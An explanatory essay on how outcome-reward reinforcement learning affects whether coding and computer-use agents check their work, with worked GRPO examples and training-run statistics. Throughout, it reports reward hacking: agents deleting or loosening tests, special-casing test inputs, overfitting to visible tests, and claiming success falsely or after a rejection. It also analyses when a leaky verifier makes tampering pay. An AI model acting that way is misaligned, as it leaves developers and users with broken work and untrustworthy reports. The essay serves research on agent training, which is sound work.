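# How outcome-based reinforcement learning shapes agents' habits of checking their work

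## Agents, checks and rewards for the final result

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, change them and run commands. A computer-use agent works through the screen, receiving screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Developers increasingly train both by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. The score usually depends only on the final state of the task, so an agent that tested its work carefully gets the same score as one that tested nothing if their work is equally good. It is therefore not obvious whether this training teaches agents to check their work or to skip the checks, tamper with the tests and claim success.

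### A bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a website's login function lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. This bug comes from an illustrative task in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to measuring what agents can do, but the run that follows is invented.

The agent receives the code and a short description of the bug, then finds and reads the login function. Before changing anything, it could reproduce the bug with a short script that submits an empty password and prints the response. This takes one extra step and gives the agent a result to compare against later. Suppose it instead goes straight to the edit and adds a line that refuses any password equal to the empty string.

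After the edit, the agent can run the existing tests, write a new one, or do neither. If the existing tests all log in with ordinary passwords, they would catch an edit that broke ordinary logins. But they passed even with the bug, so they can't show whether the edit fixed it. A new test that submits an empty password would fail if the bug were still there.

If a test fails, the agent can look for the cause. It can also delete the test, loosen its requirements, or add a special case to the login code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. It then submits its patch (the set of changes to the code) with a short summary such as "fixed, all tests pass", which may be true or false.

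A grading program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs tests that the agent never saw. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, one test submits an empty password and the other submits a null (no value). The patch rejects the empty password but accepts the null, so the attempt scores 0. If the agent had tried a null itself, it would have found the bug in time to fix it.

Real training tasks have a similar structure. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team builds them from pull requests that were accepted, meaning changes that programmers proposed to public code projects and the maintainers approved. A pipeline separates each change into the repair and its accompanying tests, then restores the project to its state before the repair. It keeps the grading script only if the script fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. This shows that the script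 can distinguish the original bug from the original repair, but not that it would reject every wrong patch or accept every right one. The team acknowledges that the procedure doesn't guarantee that the tests match the written instructions.

### The terms

Researchers call the model under training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. One complete attempt, including every action and everything the agent saw, is a *rollout* or *trajectory*. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the actions and returns the results. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. This matters for checking because a harness can run tests or take screenshots without a tool call from the model.

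The *verifier* is the program, test suite or other model that decides the final score. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a task consists of a starting repository, a description of the issue and a verifier. The reward R(τ) for a trajectory τ is 1 if the final patch passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final patch and not on how well the agent debugged along the way.

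A *process reward* is given for intermediate steps, such as writing a test that exposes the bug. Process and outcome rewards each have drawbacks. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes rewards from running the code as faithful but often sparse, delayed or resource-intensive, and substitute measures as denser but less reliable indicators of whether the code works. For example, a reward for every test run would be dense, but an agent could collect it by running worthless tests.

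*Visible tests* are tests the agent can read or run while it works, and *hidden tests* are withheld until grading. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Whether a trick works depends on the set-up. For example, deleting a visible test earns nothing if the grader uses its own copy, but may earn full marks if the grader runs whatever tests the agent left behind.

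A *check* is any step an agent takes to learn whether its earlier work had the intended effect. It is a *genuine check* if it could have revealed that the work was wrong and if the agent uses the result. Running the old login tests is a check, but it is not a genuine check of whether the empty-password bug is gone.

### The Save button

The equivalent task in computer use looks simpler. After an agent edits a document and clicks Save, it must work out whether the file was saved to disk.

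In the coding task, a test result exists only if the agent runs a test. In computer use, the agent usually receives a new screenshot without having to decide to check its work. In the loop that OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes, the harness carries out the model's actions, captures the screen and sends the new image back. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the screenshot is one of the actions the model can request. Claude typically puts one at the end of a batch of actions, and the application can attach one if Claude doesn't. The number of screenshots is therefore a poor measure of how careful an agent is. The relevant habit is the *post-action screen check*, in which the agent compares the new screen with the effect it expected.

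Timing can spoil that comparison. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop, use fixed pauses after each action, ranging from 0 to 10 seconds. A screenshot taken after a short pause can show a half-drawn window, while one taken after a long pause can miss a "saved" message that has already vanished. Waiting until the screen stops changing doesn't fully solve this, because a page may pause while it is still loading. Some harnesses leave the timing to the agent. The instructions for EvoCUA-32B, reproduced in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), include a warning that the agent may need to wait and take successive screenshots before the result of an action shows.

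An agent can misread a screen even after it has stopped changing. Clicking Save may open a dialog that asks for a file name, before anything has been saved to disk. *EchoPath* (2026), a system that compares screenshots from before and after each action, classifies the result as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. A newly opened Save dialog counts only as progress. The action counts as a success only if the expected result is visible in the new screenshot or other evidence proves it.

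Some of what matters is never on the screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, separates the state of the computer, which includes files, databases and application memory, from the agent's observation of it. OSWorld's grading scripts can inspect the file system directly, but the agent has to look, say by opening the folder or reopening the document. Agents do not reliably do so, and Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking. Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to take a screenshot after every step and judge the outcome before moving on.

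### How a final score changes habits along the way

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a model on example trajectories by raising the probability of the action the demonstrator took at each step. If the demonstrators ran a test after every edit, the model learns to do the same. But the examples also limit this habit. Hu and colleagues note that small errors lead an imitator into situations the examples never covered, so that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. A failed save is probably one such situation, because a demonstration in which every save succeeds doesn't teach the model to notice a failure.

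In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. It tries to fix the login bug several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. Because the model doesn't need demonstrations, it can discover useful checks that no demonstrator used, as well as shortcuts.

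A reward based only on the outcome credits the whole attempt. Suppose one attempt writes a good test, runs it twice and passes, while another edits the right line by luck, tests nothing and also passes. Both score 1, so training reinforces the good test, the pointless second run and the decision to test nothing. Over many attempts, training should come to favour whatever actually raises the chance of passing, but the signal is sparse. Hu and colleagues put typical interface tasks at 50 to 200 steps, with a single reward at the end. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *ENVS* that a failure is no more informative than a success, because it often does not reveal which earlier action caused it.

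Imitation and reinforcement learning can overlap. Zhou and colleagues search for successful attempts on a live desktop, discard the failures and fine-tune the model on the rest. The model learns by imitation, but the final result determines which attempts it imitates. This filter doesn't distinguish a lucky attempt with no checks from a careful one. Unlike reinforcement learning, the method also doesn't make the actions in failed attempts less likely.

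### Four things that "checking" can mean

Claims about whether an agent checks its work can refer to four quantities, and these can move independently.

Frequency is the easiest aspect of an agent's checking to measure. Wu and colleagues, for example, report a "post-edit test rate" of 0.301 for agents they trained only on the verifier's score. This rate is useful for comparing two training methods, but it doesn't indicate what the tests contained.

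Determining whether a check could reveal an error takes more work, because someone has to read the test or run it against the buggy code to see whether it fails. The Qwen pipeline likewise requires its grading scripts to fail on buggy code. An agent could run the old login tests after every edit, and so score perfectly on how often it checks, without ever testing an empty password.

Agents can also ignore a negative result. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied small computer-use agents of the kind that run on local hardware. In one experiment, a review step rejected premature claims that the task was done and explained to the agent what was wrong. The agent, built on the model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, declared the task done again after 73.4% of rejections. Some rejections may have been mistaken, but 75.9% of the rejected cases ended in failure, so the agent was mostly ignoring warnings it needed,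 and more frequent checks would not have helped much.

The last quantity is whether the final report is true. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but success depends only on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A *false success claim* of this sort need not be deceptive, since an agent that never checked may not know that anything went wrong. An agent can also have poor checking habits and still report honestly, if it tests nothing and says so. In the login task, the summary does not affect the score, so the reward alone gives the agent no reason to make it accurate.

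### Two opposed expectations

One view is that outcome rewards should teach agents to check their work even if checking isn't rewarded directly. For example, an agent that tests its patch with an empty password and then a null finds the flaw, fixes it and scores 1, while an agent that submits immediately scores 0. If this happens often enough, training will favour the checks. But the policy must already check occasionally, because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs in its attempts. The checks must also catch the kinds of error the verifier catches, and the agent must be able to fix what it finds.

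Rewarding the final result may instead discourage checking, because every test uses up steps and time, and attempts have limits (Wu and colleagues allowed 40 steps during training). Where the first edit is usually right, or where the agent cannot fix the problems a test finds, checking doesn't improve the result and training may weaken the habit. Tests that leak information about the verifier are a further problem, because the agent can then aim to pass those tests rather than solve the task. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of its model Qwen-Turbo's attempts at training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* reports that in 30% of the attempts the model fitted its code too closely to the visible tests, and in 3.7% it tampered with tests.

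Those habits did not obviously help agents pass the verifier. Overfitted attempts passed 51.6% of the time and tampering attempts 47.3%, against 60.0% for all attempts, in an environment that the team had already hardened against known tricks. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up only 4.3% of the total but passed 72.3% of the time. These are correlations, and hard tasks may well lead to both more tampering and more failure. Still, they suggest that how much a shortcut helps depends a good deal on what the verifier fails to block.

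Both expectations could hold, on different tasks or for different models. Counting test runs alone would not tell them apart, because an agent that reruns the visible tests twenty times, adding a special case for each input, would look very diligent by that measure.

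## What a final reward pays for: the theory

Whether outcome rewards encourage checking depends on how much a check raises the chance of passing the verifier. A simple mathematical model lets us calculate this. It is only an illustration, because its numbers are invented and it treats checking as a single yes-or-no decision.

### A model of one check

An agent has finished an edit and can either check it once or submit it straight away. It checks with probability p. Training changes p indirectly, through an underlying number θ (a logit) that can take any value and that converts to a probability by p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If the attempt passes with probability s₁ after a check and s₀ without one, the expected reward is J = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀. Its slope is

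dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

Training moves θ to raise J, so checks become more common if s₁ is larger than s₀ and rarer if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) determines how fast this happens. It is 0.25 for an agent that checks half the time and about 0.01 for one that checks once in a hundred attempts, so a useful habit that starts out rare grows slowly. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) analyses GRPO with a similar derivation, in which each whole attempt has its own logit.

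The difference between s₁ and s₀ has three parts:

s₁ − s₀ = e·d·r − (1 − e)·a·b − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | chance that the edit contains an error the verifier would catch | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| d | chance that the check detects such an error | 0.6 |
| r | chance that the agent then repairs it | 0.5 |
| a | chance of a false alarm when the edit is correct | 0.1 |
| b | chance that a false alarm leads the agent to spoil correct work | 0.2 |
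| k | success lost because the check uses up steps or time | 0.02 |

The first part is the share of attempts that checking changes from failing to passing. The second is the share it breaks because the agent changes code that was already right. When half of all edits contain an error, the sum is 0.15 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.12, so checking raises the pass rate from 50% to 62%. When only one edit in ten contains an error, the sum is 0.03 − 0.018 − 0.02 = −0.008, so checking lowers the pass rate from 90% to 89.2%. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 12.5%.

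A policy that makes fewer errors can therefore rationally check less, so a fall in checking during training, which some of the runs in the next section show, doesn't by itself mean the agent has become careless. But the gain from checking at the high error rate is fifteen times the loss from checking at the low one, so a good policy should lose the habit slowly unless something else discourages checking. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart, and they are equally common, the average gain from checking is 0.056 and it should learn to check everywhere.

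The term e counts only errors that the verifier would catch. Suppose no hidden test in the login task submits a null password. An agent that tries one, finds the flaw and fixes it has done better work for the same score, and has used part of its budget to do so.

The closest formal theory, in Hanna and Corrado's *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), is about thinking, which they define as actions that earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged but lead the agent to act better afterwards. They prove that the best possible policy never thinks, because it already takes the right action and thinking would only delay the reward. But a policy that is still learning can benefit from thinking. In their simplest example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions starts with two habits, walking away from the goal and walking towards it, and a single thought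 switches it from the first to the second. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer thinks when it is near the goal, and after ten it never thinks.

In their second experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid had to visit two corners in order. Thoughts fell from about 30% of its actions to about 15%, but no further. The agent had learned to think once before each corner and never found the policy that needs no thoughts.

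Running a test, unlike thinking, can give the agent new information about the code. Hanna and Corrado assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment, and they leave the case of hidden facts to future work. Their proof that thinking eventually becomes useless therefore doesn't extend to running tests. In the model above, the agent keeps checking indefinitely if even the best available policy gets more than one edit in eight wrong.

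### Finding an error without repairing it

Suppose the agent can detect errors but never repair them, so r = 0. The first term is then zero, which leaves −(1 − e)·a·b − k, or −0.03 when half of all edits are wrong. The formula no longer contains d, so detecting more errors would not help.

An agent that reports "a null password still gets in, and I couldn't fix it" has told the user something valuable. But the verifier runs only the patch, so the agent gets no more reward for this honest report than for writing "all tests pass". If the grader also read the summary, a confident false claim might raise the score.

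Training may even make the agent less likely to run the test that found the error. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) points out that standard GRPO assigns the same advantage (the number that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt) to every token of an answer, so a good test in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the bad edit. The penalties and rewards may balance out if similar tests appear in enough successful attempts, but they won't if the agent can rarely use what its tests reveal. In Lee and Choi's experiment, a computer-use agent kept claiming success after a reviewer had rejected the claim, so a better reviewer would have helped it little.

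An experiment on data-analysis agents suggests that training can worsen work the final score doesn't measure. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about tables and record the computations and inferences behind its claims. This recorded evidence supported 85.29% of the claims in the model's answers before reinforcement learning, and 76.46% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

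The model above could explain that fall as the loss of an unrewarded habit. It can't explain why the overall benchmark score also fell, from 70.42 to 65.35, since training on results should have improved them. The evidence may have been helping the agent reach correct answers, or this training run may have gone badly. A reward that also covered the intermediate steps raised both figures above their starting points, to 87.61% and 73.68.

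### Eight attempts under GRPO

In practice the training program doesn't know s₁ or s₀ and has to learn from a handful of attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / (std(R₁, …, R_G) + ε)

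where G is the number of attempts and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent attempts the login task eight times. It checks its work in four attempts, and three of those pass. It skips the check in the other four, and two of those pass. Five of the eight attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each pass has an advantage of 0.375/0.484, or about +0.775, and each failure has an advantage of −0.625/0.484, or about −1.291. The advantages sum to 3 × 0.775 − 1.291, or about +1.03, for the attempts with a check and about −1.03 for those without, so the update makes checking more likely.

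A theorem about reasoning has the same form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) shows that the expected GRPO advantage of an answer with correct reasoning approaches (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, where p is the share of answers with correct reasoning, α and β are the chances of a correct final answer with and without it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If checking takes the place of correct reasoning, the example's figures give 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5)/0.484, or 0.258 for each attempt that checks, and the four attempts that check again total 1.03.

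However, the theorem assumes that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, which is easy to accept. The corresponding assumption for checks is that s₁ exceeds s₀, which is the point in dispute.

The result from a single group is also unreliable. If one of the three successful checkers had failed, or one of the two unsuccessful skippers had passed, the two halves would have tied. With the model's true pass rates of 62% and 50%, a group split four and four favours the checkers only about half the time. The skippers come out ahead in 24% of such groups, and the two tie in the other 26%. Training has to average over many groups before a real advantage of twelve points shows up reliably, and noise could easily hide an effect as small as −0.008.

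If all eight attempts in a group pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which a 9-billion-parameter coding model made eight attempts at each task for a reward of 1 or 0. All attempts failed in 50.9% of groups and all passed in 7.8%, which left 41.4% with mixed results. (This run didn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that step, the sums in the example would be +0.5 and −0.5, so their signs wouldn't change.) Training therefore doesn't reinforce a careful diagnosis on a task the model never solves, or a sensible decision to skip the check on a task it always solves.

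### A verifier that leaks

The same calculation applies to shortcuts. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests with probability q, that tampering passes with probability g, and that honest work passes with probability s. The slope for tampering is q(1 − q)(g − s), so training strengthens tampering whenever g exceeds s.

This makes hard tasks the most vulnerable to shortcuts. A trick that passes 40% of the time is a bad choice when honest work passes 80% of the time, but an excellent one when honest work passes 5% of the time. The verifier may be equally easy to fool in both cases, but the agent's ability to do the task differs. Improving an agent's skill can therefore make a shortcut less attractive without any change to the verifier.

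GRPO's normalisation strengthens this effect. If seven honest attempts fail and one tampering attempt passes, the mean reward is 0.125, and the tampering attempt has an advantage of about +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others. On an easier task, where the tampering attempt is one of seven passes, its advantage is only +0.38. In the coding run described above, every honest attempt failed in about half of the groups. Such groups do not reinforce honest work, and a single successful tampering attempt in one of them would train the agent to tamper.

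In the Qwen Team's review, attempts that tampered with tests passed less often than attempts in general. But these averages pool easy and hard tasks, while GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so tampering could still have scored higher than other attempts on tasks where the model was stuck.

Random errors in the verifier are much less dangerous. If the verifier passes some wrong patches and fails some right ones regardless of how the agent produced them, the gain from checking is multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests corrections for this kind of noise in an experiment where 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of right ones fail. At those rates, a gain of 0.12 from a check would fall to 0.084. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general rule for GRPO in a model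 with only good and bad answers. Accuracy rises if the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate, drifts if they are equal and collapses if it is lower.

That rule doesn't protect against tampering. A verifier can judge nearly all of the agent's current patches correctly and still have a weakness that the agent later learns to exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet extended the theory of random errors to exploitable ones under GRPO, so the condition g > s is only a reasonable first approximation.

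Exploration matters as much as the size of the leak. If the policy never tries a shortcut, q is zero and so is the slope. But even a model that tampers once in 10,000 attempts would be expected to tamper once or twice in the coding run above, which had 16,928 attempts. Whether that is enough for training to reinforce tampering depends on luck and on whether the trick works the first time.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger. Accuracy finished at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier, and levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening "Certainly". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage followed the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, a product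 approximately equal to q(1 − q)(g − s) when q is small.

A leak can also stay harmless. In another study in the survey, incomplete tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and wrong programs did not pass more often over 800 training steps. Perhaps the wrong programs that passed had no common feature for the model to learn.

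### Step limits, length penalties and discounting

The model's k is small, but developers can make it large without intending to discourage checks. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* limited training attempts to 60 turns, and those in the GRPO run averaged 52.19, so many must have had little room for another round of tests. The paper raised the limit to 150 turns for evaluation, partly to leave the agent room to verify its work. An agent trained this way learns how much checking is worthwhile when turns are scarce, and may keep that habit when they are plentiful.

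k also depends on how training treats unfinished attempts. If an attempt that runs out of turns scores 0, its tests are penalised along with the rest of the attempt. If the training program leaves the attempt out of the update, as this run's rules for usable attempts imply, the agent learns nothing from running out of turns. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that penalising truncated answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

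Length penalties are a more deliberate incentive. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on its model *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a method that gives shorter successful answers more weight than longer ones. The method applies only once a large enough share of the attempts at a task succeed, and it doesn't penalise failed attempts for their length. The laboratory found that the penalty made answers much shorter, while rewards developed similarly with and without it. It developed the method for long written reasoning, where the extra length may well be waste.

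The same rule could remove useful checks if it were applied to the eight login attempts. This example assumes that the three successful attempts that checked are equally long and the two that skipped checking are equally short. If the longest successes get half the weight of the shortest, the total advantage of the attempts that checked falls from +1.03 to +0.37. If they get a fifth, it falls to −0.40, and training discourages checking even though the attempts that checked passed more often. The total becomes negative when the longest successes get less than one third of the weight of the shortest.

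Other methods put the incentive into the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Serial GRPO, which interrupts one line of reasoning at several points, prompts for an answer at each, and gives more reward to correct answers that come earlier. Under such a rule, checking an already correct answer can only reduce the reward by delaying that answer.

The classical way to penalize delay is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. Hanna and Corrado show that an agent stops thinking when one more thought no longer improves the outcome enough to offset the discount. With a discount of 1% per step, a check that raises the pass rate from 50% to 62% stops being worthwhile if it takes 22 steps or more. Standard GRPO has no such discount, since all tokens of an attempt share one advantage. But the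 version analysed in *Self-Aligned Reward* averages over the length of each answer, so tokens in a long answer are each reinforced less for a success, and penalized less for a failure, than tokens in a short one.

### What the model leaves out

The model keeps d fixed, but training can change how well an agent recognises its own errors. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how well models trained by reinforcement learning judge their own attempts. As the models got better at the tasks, they also got better at judging whether their final answers were right. They sometimes got worse at verifying the individual steps, although checking steps was the more accurate way to judge attempts on mathematics and code. The exception was a model specialised in agent tasks, which verified steps well. The paper attributes this to training over many steps. Outcome rewards might therefore make an agent better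 at recognising that its patch is wrong but worse at finding the faulty line, which would raise d and lower r.

This assumes the verifier is independent of the agent. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines what happens when one model both produces the answers and scores them. The model can increase its reward by approving more of what it already does, and it drifts towards approving everything. In one run without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, dropped by about 19 points in 400 training steps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) separates the two skills by giving self-verification its own reward.

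This account also assumes, for simplicity, that attempts with and without checks start with equally good edits. A sensible agent checks when it has doubts, so attempts with checks may start with more errors and pass less often, even if every check helps. Over many attempts, GRPO can still learn to favor checking doubtful edits, because skipping those checks leads to even more failures. Within one group of eight attempts, however, the checks may appear to cause the failures.

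Finally, training can change behaviour in ways that have little to do with incentives. Gupta and Joshi recount a study in which the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the algorithm amplified habits the model already had or the model had seen the benchmark's problems before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. If random rewards can produce gains of that size, an agent that starts to run more or fewer tests during training may not have learned how useful tests are.

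## Counts of checking during the training of coding agents

In theory, outcome rewards can make checking more or less common, depending on the model, the tasks and how much room an attempt has for extra steps. Developers can see which happens by counting the checks in their agents' logs during training. Of three studies from 2026 that did this, two found more checking late in training than at the start, and the third found about half as much.

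### Accounts of checking that emerged in training

The idea that rewarding final answers can teach a model to check itself became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was rewarded mainly for correct final answers, and it began to interrupt its own solutions to reconsider earlier steps. It only reread its own text and did not run tests. DeepSeek presented the habit as having emerged in training. Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues disputed that in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They found similar self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, so training may only have amplified the habit.

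Developers of coding agents have since described similar changes in the use of real tests. In July 2025 Agentica and Together AI reported that DeepSWE, an agent they trained by reinforcement learning alone, had learned to consider edge cases and run regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, wrote in October 2025 that its model Composer had learned during reinforcement learning to write and run unit tests on its own. These descriptions include no counts, so they don't establish how often the agents tested their work or whether the starting models already did so.

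In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tested too much. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful attempts by two other models, then trained it with GRPO. Early in the reinforcement learning, the agent sometimes kept writing and revising tests without submitting a patch. About 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns and scored 0. When the researchers graded the code these attempts left behind, they found that 24.3% of them, or about 5% of all attempts, had already resolved the issue. They mainly blame tests that were stricter than the task required and a lack of confidence that led the agent to repeat its checks unnecessarily.

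The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. Leaving unfinished attempts out of the update, as DeepSWE's developers had recommended, also led to collapse. Training became stable once Song and colleagues graded the code left by unfinished attempts and gave a reward of 0.5 if it passed, compared with 1 for a passing patch that the agent had submitted itself. An agent that wrote a correct fix but kept testing until it ran out of turns still received a reward, but only half as much as if it had submitted the fix.

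Attempts then grew longer, and the trained agent ran more shell commands and made more edits than it had before reinforcement learning. The researchers think it was probably using the extra turns to explore and verify its work, but they didn't count tests separately from other shell commands, such as directory listings. Their clearest evidence about checking comes from the early failures, where more checking made the agent worse.

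### More checks on the finished work

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 tasks built from open-source projects. To make each task, a team of agents chose a working feature, deleted its code and the project's own tests for it, and described the behaviour that the model had to restore. The grading tests stayed outside the model's environment until the attempt was over, and the reward was 1 or 0. The model therefore usually had to run the program or write its own check to find out whether the restored feature worked.

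The researchers counted the distinct verification commands that the agent ran after its final edit. A project test, a short inline check, a temporary test program and a run of the program itself all counted, but repeating the same command did not. The average rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late. The agent's calls to read or search the code before its first edit also rose, from 27.2 to 40.1. Its pass rate on 200 held-out tasks of the same kind rose from 35.0% to 44.7%.

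Counting only the checks made after the final edit shows how widely the agent examined the version it submitted, but misses most of the debugging that produced that version. Suppose an agent tests its login fix with a null password, finds that the login accepts it, and edits the code again. That test isn't counted because it came before the final edit, although it may have been the most useful check in the attempt.

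Ye and colleagues also looked for the change on three benchmarks outside the training set. They compared averages over the first three and last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) for which they had data.

| Benchmark | Task | Distinct verification commands after the last edit | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | repair issues in existing projects | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
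| ProgramBench | build a whole program | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | work at the command line | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

The increase on Terminal-Bench was slightly larger than the increase on the training tasks, while the count on ProgramBench hardly changed. On SWE-bench Pro the count rose by 20%, but attempts grew 34% longer, so the agent didn't spend a larger share of its turns on these final checks. An average of 0.96 means that at least 4% of the measured attempts ended with no check after the last edit, and probably many more, since some attempts must have included several. The two smaller increases may be noise, because the researchers give no error ranges and the set of attempts they could measure varied between checkpoints.

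Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran a check had a pass rate 4.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6) than other attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Unlike a simple average over all attempts, this comparison rules out easy tasks and late checkpoints as the sole cause of the difference, but it doesn't prove that the checks caused the passes. Reading more code before the first edit, a habit that grew much more during training, was associated with a pass rate only 0.7 points higher (interval −1.9 to 3.7).

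### More attempts that run the tests

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only a small part of its 35 billion parameters for each token, with an algorithm related to GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. They trained it separately in three harnesses: OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode. Their most detailed counts of checks come from the OpenHands run, where a program scanned 420 attempts from the start of training and 420 from the end.

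| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solves the task despite a failed command along the way | 63.9% | 66.8% |

The first three rows give shares of all attempts, and the last gives a share of only the attempts in which a command failed. During the same run, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, rose from 64.0% before training to a best of 70.4%.

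Rereading an edited file became almost universal, but it is a weak check. It can reveal a misplaced line or a botched replacement, but not how the program behaves. Reproducing the failure before editing is more informative because it gives the agent a test that it knows can fail. The trained agent did this in only about one attempt in nine.

Attempts also became much longer, from 46.6 turns to 83.1, which gave agents more opportunities to run the test suite at least once. If the chance of running it on each turn had not changed, the share of attempts that did so would have risen from 85.0% to about 97%, more than it actually did. The same calculation predicts 91% for rereading, well below the observed 98.1%. The calculation is crude because agents don't choose each turn independently, but it suggests that the rise in test-suite use may come from longer attempts, while rereading became a stronger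 habit. However, Du and colleagues report that test-suite runs became more frequent in their breakdown of tool use under both OpenHands and Claude Code.

They conclude that training changed self-checking more than it changed recovery from errors. The small rise in the last row of the table supports this. The share of benchmark attempts in which the agent used up its budget repeating itself without progress also grew, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

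### A model that tested less as it improved

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, by contrast, reports a decrease in testing. In the GRPO run described earlier, Qwen3.5-9B worked through 1,058 repair tasks twice. Its average number of test executions per attempt fell 45%, from 2.87 in the first ten updates of the first pass to 1.58 in the first ten of the second. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.2% before training to 47.8% afterwards.

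The test counts come from training attempts, though, while the benchmark scores come from the evaluations with the longer turn limit, for which the paper gives no test counts. The trained model may have tested more when it had more turns, so its higher score doesn't show that it did better while testing less.

Tests per attempt also fell in two related runs. In the first, the agent received short hints from another model that explained why a repair strategy applied but did not name the code to change. Tests fell from 3.16 to 1.78 per attempt (44%). In the second, the agent received the hints, extra tools, including one for running a focused check, and automatic messages that flagged missing or failed checks. Tests fell from 2.83 to 1.21 per attempt (57%).

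The 57% figure is hard to interpret because the tools and reminders were still changing during the first five updates of the first pass, which supplied half of the "before" figure. They stayed fixed during the second pass. Both hint runs also gave hints on every task in the first pass but on only 512 of the 1,058 tasks in the second. The plain GRPO run had neither complication, so its 45% decline is the easiest of the three to interpret. It still comes from a single training run, and the paper warns that its counts don't establish a cause. But all three runs showed declines of at least 44%, so a chance fluctuation in one of them is an unlikely explanation, even though they all used the same model and tasks.

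A drop in errors doesn't explain this run's decline in testing well. The lengths of its passing and failing attempts imply that only about 27% of attempts passed over all of training, so most patches still had errors to find. The agent may have been unable to fix the errors its tests revealed, in which case testing would not have increased its reward.

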